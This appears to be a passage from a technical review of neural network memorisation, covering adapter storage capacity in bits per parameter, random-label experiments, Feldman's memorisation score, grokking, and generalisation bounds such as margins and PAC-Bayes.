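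Part of that wider gap may come from training. When Tan and colleagues tripled the step size, the MLP adapter on Qwen hardly changed, but the attention adapter ended with nothing stored. On 1,200 sequences, the attention adapter had stored 21% of the information after 4,000 steps and lost all of it by 8,000. An adapter that has stored something has the capacity to store it, so a drop in the reading during training is a sign of unstable optimisation.

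### When the output layer is the limit

Tan and colleagues also attached the rank-16 adapter to a base model with random, untrained weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia model. The obvious conclusion would be that an adapter needs the features that a model learns from text. But the untrained model also had a very small output scale. A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The highest logit that the untrained model could give was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero, so no token could get a probability above about 2%:

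$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2{,}047} \approx 0.021.$$

At that probability, the model saves at most half of the 11 bits in each token.

To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplies all the logits. They did the same for the Wikipedia model and for a model trained on artificial sequences with simple statistical patterns.

| Frozen base model | Highest possible logit | Bits per parameter, fixed scale | Bits per parameter, trainable scale |
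|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.8 | 0.71 | 3.23 |
| Artificial sequences | 18 | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Wikipedia | 27 | 2.80 | 2.96 |

With one extra parameter, the adapter on the untrained model went from the worst result to the best. These are single runs, but the change is far too large to be chance. The exact mechanism is less clear. Storing half of the information in the 2,048 training sequences would still have given 3.6 bits per parameter, so the 2% limit does not by itself explain the measured 0.71. Presumably the adapter could rarely get near the limit, because a token reaches it only when the model's internal state lines up exactly with that token's output weights.

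### Zero readings on large data sets

The strangest failures occurred when an adapter had too much to memorise. The table shows results for a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B after 16,000 steps.

| Random sequences | Bits offered per parameter | Share stored | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0 | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 4.1 | 54% | 2.22 |
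| 6,400 | 8.2 | 0% | 0 |

(The 98% in the first row is almost the maximum. All the sequences begin from the same start token, so even a perfect memory needs about ten bits to tell which of the 800 is coming.)

An experimenter who tried only 6,400 sequences would conclude that the adapter can store nothing, although it stored 1.2 million bits with 3,200. The measured capacity at 6,400 is zero because Tan and colleagues count the saving on each sequence separately and replace negative savings with zero. Before training, Qwen's predictions are suited to real text, so it needs 1,068 bits for an average random sequence instead of 704. The adapter must remove this average excess of 364 bits before any saving counts. With 6,400 sequences, training reduced the code length of unseen random sequences to about 840 bits, because the adapter learned that all the tokens are about equally common. But it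 didn't bring any training sequence below 704 bits.

The deficit also makes it hard to compare base models. A similar adapter on Pythia-70M, a small language model with a deficit of 1,254 bits, reached at most 0.73 bits per parameter. That reading came from the smallest data set and had doubled over the last 8,000 steps, so it probably reflects the length of training more than the adapter's limit.

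### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues then measured how much an adapter stores about its training examples when it learns an ordinary task. They compared two training methods on the same rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In supervised fine-tuning, the adapter learns to reproduce the correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces eight answers to each question and learns from a reward for the correct ones. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 questions.

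The first task was adding three-digit numbers, and both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Real answers have no uniform baseline, so Tan and colleagues measured how many bits the adapter saved on the training answers compared with the original model, then subtracted the saving on 2,000 unseen answers. The remainder should be specific to the training examples. Because one half of the questions might be easier than the other, they also trained control adapters on different additions and subtracted the difference those adapters showed between the two halves.

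Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits of information on its training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The ratio of roughly three to one is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and the controls varied by up to 36 bits. Supervised fine-tuning also used a step size ten times larger. Tan and colleagues chose standard settings for each method, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

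In the second task, they hid secrets among the training examples, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user. Each code carries 6.6 bits. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in these codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits each. GRPO stored none of the information in either. It can learn an answer only after the model has produced it and earned a reward, and the model never guessed any of the eight-digit numbers. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model gave 1,536 answers, and at most ten were right.

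This zero is also partly due to the scoring. Under GRPO, the code length of the most frequent two-digit secrets fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, and it fell furthest for the secret that the model had guessed most often. The adapter had learned a little, but the score stays at zero until the code length drops below 6.6 bits.

People often share adapters without sharing the private data behind them, and Tan and colleagues point out that an adapter's capacity limits how much of that data it can reveal. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters, built for a model with 7 billion, could hold about 10 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter. This estimate is a lower bound on capacity, so it can't serve as a safety limit. The only firm upper limit is the size of the adapter's file, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

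### Diagnosing a failure to fit

The cases above suggest a set of checks to make before blaming a poor fit on low capacity.

| Possible cause | What to try | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | Train several times longer | The stored bits keep rising |
| Weak optimisation | Change the step size, the optimiser and the starting point | Some runs store much more, or the reading falls during training |
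| Regularisation | Switch off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation | The fit recovers |
| Restricted output | Work out the highest probability that the model can give, and make the output scale trainable | The fit recovers with one extra parameter |
| Oversized data set | Use less data, and look at code lengths before negative savings become zero | Smaller data sets give a higher total |
| Low capacity | Enlarge the data set, then the model | The total stays level with more data and rises with more parameters |

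Repeated inputs can also put a ceiling on the fit.

The step size needs particular care. In a trial with 1,600 sequences and 4,000 steps, Tan and colleagues' adapter on Qwen stored 57%, 76% or 86% of the information, depending on which of three step sizes they used. The largest step size stored the most, but it made training break down for a rank-16 adapter on another model.

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* sets three conditions for deciding that training has finished. The gradient, or slope, of the loss must be close to zero. The loss must have stopped changing. And the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves, must have no negative eigenvalues, because a negative one means the loss can still fall in some direction. These conditions rule out a run that stopped early or got stuck on a saddle point, but not one that settled in a poor minimum, so a failed run is still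 worth repeating from new starting points.

AlexNet's failure to fit random labels with weight decay could have come from the regularisation or from short training, and a longer run with weight decay left on would help to tell which. An experimenter who wants to measure the effective capacity of a complete training recipe should leave its regularisers on and report any failure to fit as a property of the recipe.

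Enlarging the model is the least decisive check, because an improvement may only mean that training has become easier. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that larger transformers memorise the same random data in fewer passes.

### Comparing figures from different experiments

Capacity measured in bits per parameter depends heavily on the protocol. For the rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the largest data set that it fits almost completely gives about 1 bit per parameter. Using the highest total after 16,000 steps gives 2.22, and continuing to 64,000 steps gives 2.53.

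The scoring rules also differ. Collins and colleagues score only the network's answers, while Morris and colleagues and Tan and colleagues use its probabilities. Replacing negative savings with zero hides partial learning, as the adapters on oversized data sets showed. If negative savings are kept, a single label can cancel the savings on several well-memorised ones, because a label to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion takes 30 bits to encode. Song and Ye keep negative savings, and they also trained their small transformers with dropout, strong weight decay and early stopping. Their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter therefore doesn't show that their transformers have less than a quarter of the capacity of those that Morris and colleagues trained.

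A parameter count can mean different things for different networks. An adapter's count includes only its trainable parameters, although they act through a much larger frozen network. Recurrent networks use each parameter several times for one input, and Collins and colleagues found that the ones they tested stored more information per parameter when given a few extra steps.

Comparisons within one protocol are safer. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on the small base model, the adapters ranked in the same order after every length of training. The gaps were less stable. The rank-16 adapter stored 96% as much per parameter as the whole model after 16,000 steps, but only 86% as much after 256,000.

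## Whether a model that can memorise noise memorises real data

A network that fits random labels perfectly must have memorised them, because the images contain no information about the labels. A lookup table memorises true labels in the same way as random ones. But a network trained on true labels can also lower its training loss by learning what dogs look like, so we can't infer from its ability to memorise how much it relies on memorisation when the labels are true.

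### Early differences between real and random data

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues looked for signs that networks learn real data differently from noise. A lookup table stores every example equally easily, so a network that worked like one should learn all examples about equally easily. The researchers trained an MLP with two hidden layers for one pass through the data, repeated this 100 times with different initialisations and data orders, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When Gaussian noise replaced the inputs, the counts varied no more than they would if every example had the same chance of being misclassified.

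Random labels on real images gave an intermediate result, with more variation than chance would produce. This can happen because the label 7, for example, may by luck be slightly too common among handwritten digits with a closed loop. A network can learn that accidental pattern, just as the straight line fitted the accidental tilt in the shuffled heights.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues measured how strongly each training example affected the loss during training. They used 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a tiny network with two layers of 16 units. With real digits, only some examples had a large effect, while with random data nearly all did.

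They also replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. The networks reached their best accuracy on held-out images before they had fitted most of the training set, then got worse as they fitted the false labels. Stephenson and colleagues saw networks give mislabelled pictures their correct labels early in training. They suggest that correctly labelled pictures of cats all push the network's weights in a similar direction, while those with random labels push in many directions, so their contributions largely cancel out at the start of training.

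One of the contrasts between noise and real data may depend on the set-up. Arpit and colleagues found that larger data sets took more passes to fit, and that the increase was much steeper for noise than for real data. Attri and Guth's networks needed fewer passes on larger data sets, and the reduction was the same for true and random labels.

Arpit and colleagues tested whether regularisers could block memorisation without harming learning. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of regulariser at many strengths, using either true or random labels. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. It sharply reduced the fit to random labels but barely changed accuracy on held-out images with true labels.

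These experiments are good evidence that networks don't learn real data as a list of unrelated facts, but they provide less evidence about the end of training. A network that learns the easy digits in its first pass through the data may still memorise the hard ones later, and most networks of this kind eventually fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones.

### What networks learn from random labels

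Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise. This definition works best if such networks learn only the labels, but *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows that they also learn something about the images.

Their theorem concerns the first layer of a network. Small patches of a photograph vary more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels usually get brighter or darker together. The principal components of the data are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. If the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the initial weights have no preferred direction, then after training on random labels the weights vary, on average, along the same principal components as the data. The proof uses the symmetry of the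 initial weights and the random labels. Neither favours any direction, so only the variation in the data can make training treat two directions differently.

The initial weights already satisfy this condition because they vary equally in every direction. Training changes how far they spread along each component. In the experiments, this spread usually grew with the variation in the data up to a point and then shrank.

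Training on random labels can help a network learn later tasks. Maennel and colleagues trained a convolutional network, VGG16, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, and then on 25,000 different photographs. It learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were true or random. Training also makes weights larger, which can itself speed up later learning, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before training on the second set.

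They then computed starting weights for a small network with three convolutional layers without using any labels, from the principal components of the images and of each layer's outputs. After 100 training steps on true labels, the network classified 40% of test images correctly, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps the figures were 56% and 53%. This matched the benefit of copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels, so the benefit of those layers came from what they had learned about the images.

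With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, however, the same VGG16 network learned the second task more slowly than a freshly initialised one. Many ReLU units in its later layers had become so specialised that they output zero for almost every image once the task changed. Final accuracy on true labels was also lower after random-label training, even in the case where learning was faster.

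### Useful features from random labels and altered images

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation because it gives the network a weak form of supervision. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) used it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* and got a much larger effect. They gave each photograph one random label and trained on randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended versions of it. Their network consisted of an encoder that turns an image into a list of features and a small MLP that turns the features into a label. After training, they discarded the MLP and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features.

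The table shows the accuracy of this method with a ResNet-18 encoder, a standard convolutional network.

| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random initial weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% |

Without augmentation, training on random labels ruined the features, although the earliest layers lost little. With augmentation, the features became nearly as good as those from true labels without augmentation, and the network still fitted every random label on the original images. Neither the loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 passes, and then both improved quickly.

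Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The altered versions add so many training images that the network can no longer memorise each one separately. To fit the labels, it has to treat a cropped, greyish cat and its mirror image as the same photograph, and features that ignore such changes also help tell cats from dogs. Two experiments support this explanation. When every altered copy had its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and with enough copies the network could not fit them within 5,000 passes. When all copies of a photograph shared one random label, more copies led to better features.

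A further test used 1,000 photographs with random labels and replaced the altered copies of each one with 50 other photographs of the same true class. The accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 photographs, although the replacements should have been ideal copies because they show real variation within a class. The network can learn that two crops come from one photograph, but not that 50 different cats belong together when thousands of other cats have other labels.

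The useful information in these experiments therefore comes from the images and from the experimenter, who knows that a flipped image of a cat still shows a cat. The random labels add none, so fitting them is still fitting noise. But in a single training run, the same network memorised its labels in one part and learned good features in another. The encoder's features predicted the true classes but did no better than chance on the random labels, while the MLP showed the reverse pattern. Stephenson and colleagues found a similar division when they permuted half the labels. Memorisation appeared mainly in the last layers, and resetting those layers to their weights from earlier in training restored much of the accuracy on new images.

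### Memorisation of a single label

To measure how much a network memorises when its labels are true, one needs a definition that doesn't mention noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposes comparing networks trained with and without a particular example. For a training procedure and a data set, the memorisation of example *i* is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{network gives } x_i \text{ the label } y_i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{same} \mid \text{trained without } i),$$

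where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. If networks recognise a photograph of a dog whether or not they have trained on it, its score is 0. If they call it a dog only after training on it, its score is 1.

The average memorisation score is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on left-out examples. A left-out example is new to the model, so the expected average equals the expected generalisation gap and can be estimated from published results. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception and three-layer MLP both fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10. A model can only guess a left-out random label, and would be right about 10% of the time, so both networks had an average memorisation of about 0.90. On the true labels, both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but Inception classified 86% of the test images correctly and the MLP only 52%. Their average memorisation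 of real labels was therefore about 0.14 and 0.48, a more than threefold difference between two networks that fitted noise equally well.

Scoring single images takes much more computation. Training without each of 50,000 images in turn, with enough repeats for a reasonably precise score, would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in some networks' training sets but not in others', so one batch of networks gave scores for all the images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller data sets.

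About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Some of these were mislabelled or unrecognisable, and others were merely unusual. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so the memorised images were slightly more useful than average. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, whose classification depended heavily on particular training images. Of these, 1,298 depended heavily on only one training image, which usually looked like the test image.

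Feldman had predicted this from a theory about rare cases. Suppose the class "bird" consists of many small groups, and the training data contain only one example of a particular group, such as herons photographed from behind. A network can't work out that example's label from the other birds, so it must either memorise the label or get the whole group wrong. Some single examples are useless because nothing like them will come up again, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the useful ones. Feldman calculates that when group sizes follow a typical long-tailed distribution, with as many groups as training examples, a method that doesn't fit examples seen only once loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to inputs that combine several rare features.

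Feldman and Zhang also object to the conclusion that Arpit and colleagues drew from dropout, because even the heavily regularised networks memorised a significant share of the random labels and still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly. A network that could memorise only a fifth of 50,000 random labels would have room for 10,000 real ones, more than the roughly 7,000 implied by the small Inception's average of 0.14.

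### Predicting random labels from a network trained on true ones

Becker and colleagues measure memorisation with their extra output layer, called a head, which predicts the random labels from the network's final features. The rest of the network trains only on the true labels. When they trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 100,000 different random labels, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training. They conclude that the network had memorised a substantial part of the training set.

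But the rest of the network never receives any information about the random labels, so the head must store them. It is big enough to do so, because this transformer's 768 final features give the head about 77 million weights, and the random labels of 1.28 million images carry about 21 million bits. The rest of the network supplies features that let the head tell the images apart. The head failed when it used an untrained network or the first layer of a trained one, so training on true labels does make individual images easier to tell apart. It might do the same for images that the network has never seen, in which case the 70% would partly reflect good features instead of memory. Training a head on random labels for unseen images would distinguish between the two explanations.

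The figure also depends on the size of the head. On CIFAR-100, a small head could predict the random labels only for small subsets of the images, while a large one reached 100% on the whole set. The runs with some false ImageNet labels are better evidence for a link with memorisation, because stronger regularisation lowered both the head's accuracy and the network's fit to those labels.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head succeeded, which pushed the head's accuracy down to chance. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they redrew the random labels at every pass, so adding a penalty was not enough to produce it. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell for both a convolutional network and a transformer.

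They suggest that memorisation helps when the data contain too few examples of each kind of image, much as Feldman's theory implies. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the data. In a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 also arises because some test images are near-copies of training images, so remembering the training images improves a network's test accuracy.

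The gain on ImageNet is harder to attribute to reduced memorisation. When the penalty applied only to the last layer, heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became more accurate, so the network had moved the information instead of removing it. When the penalty applied to all 12 layers, every head became less accurate, but test accuracy did not improve.

### Two measures that disagree

Becker and colleagues compared their measure with Feldman and Zhang's scores, image by image, on CIFAR-100. They averaged the head's success on each image over 50 training runs. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.08, although the head's success on a given image was consistent across sets of runs.

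The measures also give different results for whole data sets. The ImageNet transformer had a training accuracy of about 93% and a test accuracy of 67%, so its average memorisation by Feldman's definition was about 0.26, far below the head's 70%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty meant to prevent memorisation removed the head's ability to predict random labels. However, test accuracy fell and training accuracy did not, which widened the generalisation gap. By Feldman's definition, the network therefore memorised more of its true labels with the penalty than without it.

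Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score really measures generalisation, and that it misses some memorisation. If two training images are nearly identical, removing one hardly changes the prediction for it, so both get low scores even if the network has memorised the pair. This criticism is fair, but Feldman's score more directly measures whether a network needed to see an image to get its label right. The head shows how easily a layer's features distinguish one training image from another, and a network can distinguish two images of dogs without having memorised the label of either.

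### Models that learn the rule despite having room to memorise

Song and Ye used arithmetic to study when small transformers memorise because arithmetic, unlike photographs, has an exact rule that a network could learn instead. The task was division modulo a prime number *p*, where numbers wrap round to 0 after *p* − 1. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The models trained on half of all possible questions and had to answer the other half.

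Models of this kind store about 0.785 bits of random data per parameter. A model should be able to memorise the arithmetic answers once its capacity exceeds the information needed to list them. If models memorised whenever they could, every model above that size would fit the training questions first and learn the rule later, if at all. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Many models above that size showed no delay. With *p* = 107, there are 5,671 training questions, and listing their answers takes about 38,000 bits. A model with 137,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of about 107,000 bits, nearly three times as much. Yet in at least one of ten runs, it did well on new questions as soon as it had fitted the training ones.

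Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a model memorises the answers with how quickly it learns the rule. The time needed to memorise random data depended on how much of the model's capacity the data filled. By their fitted formula, data that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes to memorise, and data that fill half of it take about 3,100. A small model can therefore learn the rule before it memorises the answers, while a large model memorises fast enough to do that first. Across ten primes, the model size at which memorising and learning the rule took equally long closely tracked the size at which grokking began in all ten runs (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted.

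The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Song and Ye count a model size as free of delay if any of its ten runs shows none. They also record training accuracy with dropout on and validation accuracy with it off, which makes the training questions look harder to fit than they are. When they varied weight decay or the step size, knowing the crossing point did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and the setting alone. The random data had random inputs as well as random answers, so they may have been harder or easier to memorise than the arithmetic questions. Still, models with spare capacity did not always memorise first, and that observation doesn't depend on the exact crossing point.

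### What the noise fit says about a model trained on real data

A high noise fit means that memorisation could explain a close fit to the real training data, but it doesn't show how much the model memorised. In two networks with a perfect noise fit, measured memorisation of the same photographs was 0.14 for one and 0.48 for the other. The amount depends on what else there is to learn, how quickly the model learns it, and how many examples are too unusual to predict from the rest.

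A neural network that fits noise poorly may still memorise real data. With weight decay, Zhang and colleagues' AlexNet failed to fit random labels, yet its generalisation gap on the true labels implies an average memorisation of about 0.23, or some 11,500 labels. A network that already recognises most of the images may be able to memorise the exceptions, even if it can't begin to fit a data set made up only of exceptions. A poor fit to noise sets a firm limit on memorisation only if no other rule in the model's class would fit the noise better. This is true of linear regression, where least squares always finds the closest fit.

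For most purposes, the generalisation gap is a better guide to memorisation than the noise fit, and it requires only a held-out set. It is an average, so it can't identify which images a network has memorised. To find those, Feldman and Zhang had to retrain whole networks thousands of times. On CIFAR-100, they also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This method completely failed to detect the memorised images, because the earlier layers had already trained on all of them.

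## What random labels imply for theories of generalisation

Zhang and colleagues ran their random-label experiments to test theories of why large networks generalise, or do well on new data after fitting their training data. They concluded that the traditional theories can't explain this, and researchers have argued about that conclusion ever since.

### The argument

Call a measure label-blind if it depends on the model class, the training procedure and the inputs, but not on the labels. The argument then runs as follows:

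1. The same training recipe fits both true and random labels.
2. A label-blind measure takes the same value in both cases.
3. The generalisation gap differs greatly between the two cases.
4. Therefore no label-blind measure explains the size of the gap.

On CIFAR-10, the small Inception had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A guaranteed limit on the gap that is calculated from a label-blind measure is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points, which is useless for the true labels. On ImageNet, Inception V3 without regularisers had a gap of 40 points with true labels (99.53% on the training images and 59.80% on the test images) and 95 with random ones.

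The argument depends on the network fitting the random labels. If training had failed, accuracy would have been low on both training and test images, and the gap would have been small. The argument therefore doesn't apply to AlexNet with weight decay, which never fitted the random labels.

In their 2021 retrospective, Zhang and colleagues turned the argument into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. One computes the measure on true and on random labels, and rejects it if the two values are the same. The test is good for eliminating measures, but it is easy to pass. The error rate on held-out images, for example, passes without explaining why a model generalises.

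The argument rules out explanations that mention only the network, but properties of the network that don't depend on the labels can still be part of an explanation. For example, a convolutional network may have a built-in bias that suits the true labels of photographs but not random ones.

### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability

Neither the VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity depends on the true labels. For the 2016 networks, the Rademacher bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits errors as high as guessing would produce. The VC bound is vacuous even for small networks, because the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that on MNIST, a first layer of only 72 units is enough to make the bound vacuous. Such a layer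 has 56,448 weights, nearly as many as there are training images.

Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure instead of the model class. It is the largest change in the loss on any example *z* that replacing a single training example can cause:

$$\beta = \sup_{S,\,S',\,z} \bigl|\,\ell(\mathcal A(S), z) - \ell(\mathcal A(S'), z)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal A(S)$ is the model that the procedure produces from the data set *S*, and *S′* differs from *S* in one example. The expected generalisation gap is at most β, so it is small for a procedure that never depends much on any one example.

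The definition of uniform stability covers every possible data set, including randomly labelled ones. Suppose a photograph has the random label "frog" and the network has fitted it. If we change the label to "truck" and retrain, the network will output "truck". Its error on the photograph with its original label rises from 0 to 1, so β is 1. The value is the same when we train on true labels, because β describes the worst case over all data sets. Hardt and colleagues had earlier used uniform stability to bound the generalisation gap in terms of the number of training steps, but for neural networks their analysis allowed only a very few passes through the data.

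Weaker kinds of stability, such as Feldman's average memorisation score, do depend on the labels because they average over the actual distribution of the data. Feldman's score distinguishes true labels from random ones perfectly, but only because it equals the generalisation gap, so using it to explain the gap would be circular. Zhang and colleagues remark that researchers have found it difficult to use the weakest kind of stability effectively.

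### Margins

The most direct reply is to use a measure that depends on the trained network. Training on random labels produces different weights from training on true ones, so the measure can take a different value for each. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) does this with margins. A network gives each class a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.

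Raw margins mean little, because in a ReLU network without intercepts, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divide the margins by the network's spectral complexity *R*. This is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, times a correction for how far the weights lie from a reference network chosen in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for *n* examples is

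$$\text{true error} \lesssim \text{share of training margins below } \gamma + \frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\, n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\|X\|$ measures the overall size of the inputs and γ is any positive threshold.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisers. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after they divided the margins by a factor based on the network's spectral complexity, those for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins on MNIST were far larger than those on CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task, but with random labels they fell below the margins for CIFAR-10 with true labels.

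The measure therefore passes the test, but it has two weaknesses. Under it, CIFAR-100 with true labels looked just as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones, although networks can learn a good deal about CIFAR-100. The comparison also concerns the relative size of margins, not the numerical value of the bound. When Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best Rademacher bounds of this general type on real networks, the bounds were vacuous.

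In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger margins cause better generalisation. They trained pairs of identical MLPs on 1,000 MNIST digits, one with true labels and one with random labels. With no constraint on the weights, the true-label network had the larger normalised margins, as earlier work had found. They then fixed the size of each layer's weights and trained the random-label network towards margins 100 times as large as the other network's targets. This gave the random-label network the larger normalised margins, but it classified 10% of test digits correctly, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

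This is consistent with the theorem, but shows how little the theorem can guarantee here. The random-label network misclassifies about 90% of new examples, so any valid upper bound on its error must be at least that high. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins, so its bound must be higher still. However, Farhang and colleagues also found that in a standard training setup, controlling the normalised margin controlled the error on new examples. The margin can therefore affect how well a network generalises, but it doesn't explain generalisation by itself.

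### Short descriptions and PAC-Bayes bounds

Another kind of bound depends on how briefly one can describe the trained network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple version. If the network has a description of *k* bits in a code fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

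The proof uses the fact that, for any single rule chosen in advance, training error is unlikely to differ much from true error. We divide the permitted failure probability δ among all the rules, giving a share of $2^{-k}$ to each rule with a *k*-bit description. In a suitable code the shares add up to at most 1, so the bound holds for all the rules together. Rules with longer descriptions get smaller shares, so their guarantees are weaker.

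The bound separates true labels from random ones because a network must store more information to fit random labels. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images carry 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images and a description of a network that fits the labels can recover them, so the description can hardly be shorter than that. The square root then comes to 1.07, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. With true labels, the description can be much shorter if the labels follow a pattern. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues proved an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% probability. By the simple formula, a network with no training errors would need a description of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to get the same bound.

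PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single network with a distribution over networks. The experimenter chooses a distribution *P* over the weights before seeing the data and another, *Q*, afterwards. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*), which measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*:

$$\text{error of } Q \le \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

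If many networks near the trained one fit the data almost as well, *Q* can be broad and the divergence small. Dziugaite and Roy started from a trained network and searched for the *Q* with the lowest bound. On two-class MNIST with true labels, they obtained bounds of 16% to 22%, the first such guarantees for a network with more parameters than examples. A bound from held-out images was about 3%. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 3,000 would add about 16 percentage points to the bound. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for noisy MNIST were vacuous. Random two-class labels give an error of 50% on new images, so no valid bound could have been lower than that.

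The guarantee covers a stochastic network, which draws new weights from *Q* for every prediction, not the network that ordinary training produced. Many of the compression bounds are similarly limited because they apply to a compressed version of the network. The theorem doesn't prove that the original network behaves similarly, although it's reasonable to expect that it does.

### A recent bound that random labels refute

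Non-vacuous bounds now exist for much larger models. Wilson cites work from 2024 and 2025 on language models with billions of parameters, where some of the bounds get tighter as the models grow. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, go further by bounding the error of networks exactly as trained. They evaluated 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, their bound on the error was 30%.

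The random-label argument shows that the theorem behind Than and Phan's bounds can't be right. If it were, the bounds would be the strongest of all. Than and Phan divide the space of possible examples into regions and compute the bound from the training error and the number of training examples in each region. The theorem allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, but the region counts don't depend on the trained network, so a network that has memorised its labels gets the same bound as one that has learned with the same training error.

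Inception V3 is a counterexample. Its training error on the random ImageNet labels was 4.8%. If we divide the space into 100 regions with about equal numbers of images, Than and Phan's formula, with suitable settings, adds about 30 percentage points to that error. It then guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the network's error on new images is at most 34%. The actual error was 99.9%. The formula would guarantee an even lower error for a lookup table with no training errors.

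The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that averages over the training data while treating the model as fixed, which is invalid when the model depends on that data. The published bounds for real networks may all be true, since the validation errors are below them, but the theorem does not prove them.

### Whether uniform convergence can work at all

Rademacher and margin bounds both rest on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every rule in a class at once. Restricting the class to the rules that training finds can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even this may not be enough to explain generalisation.

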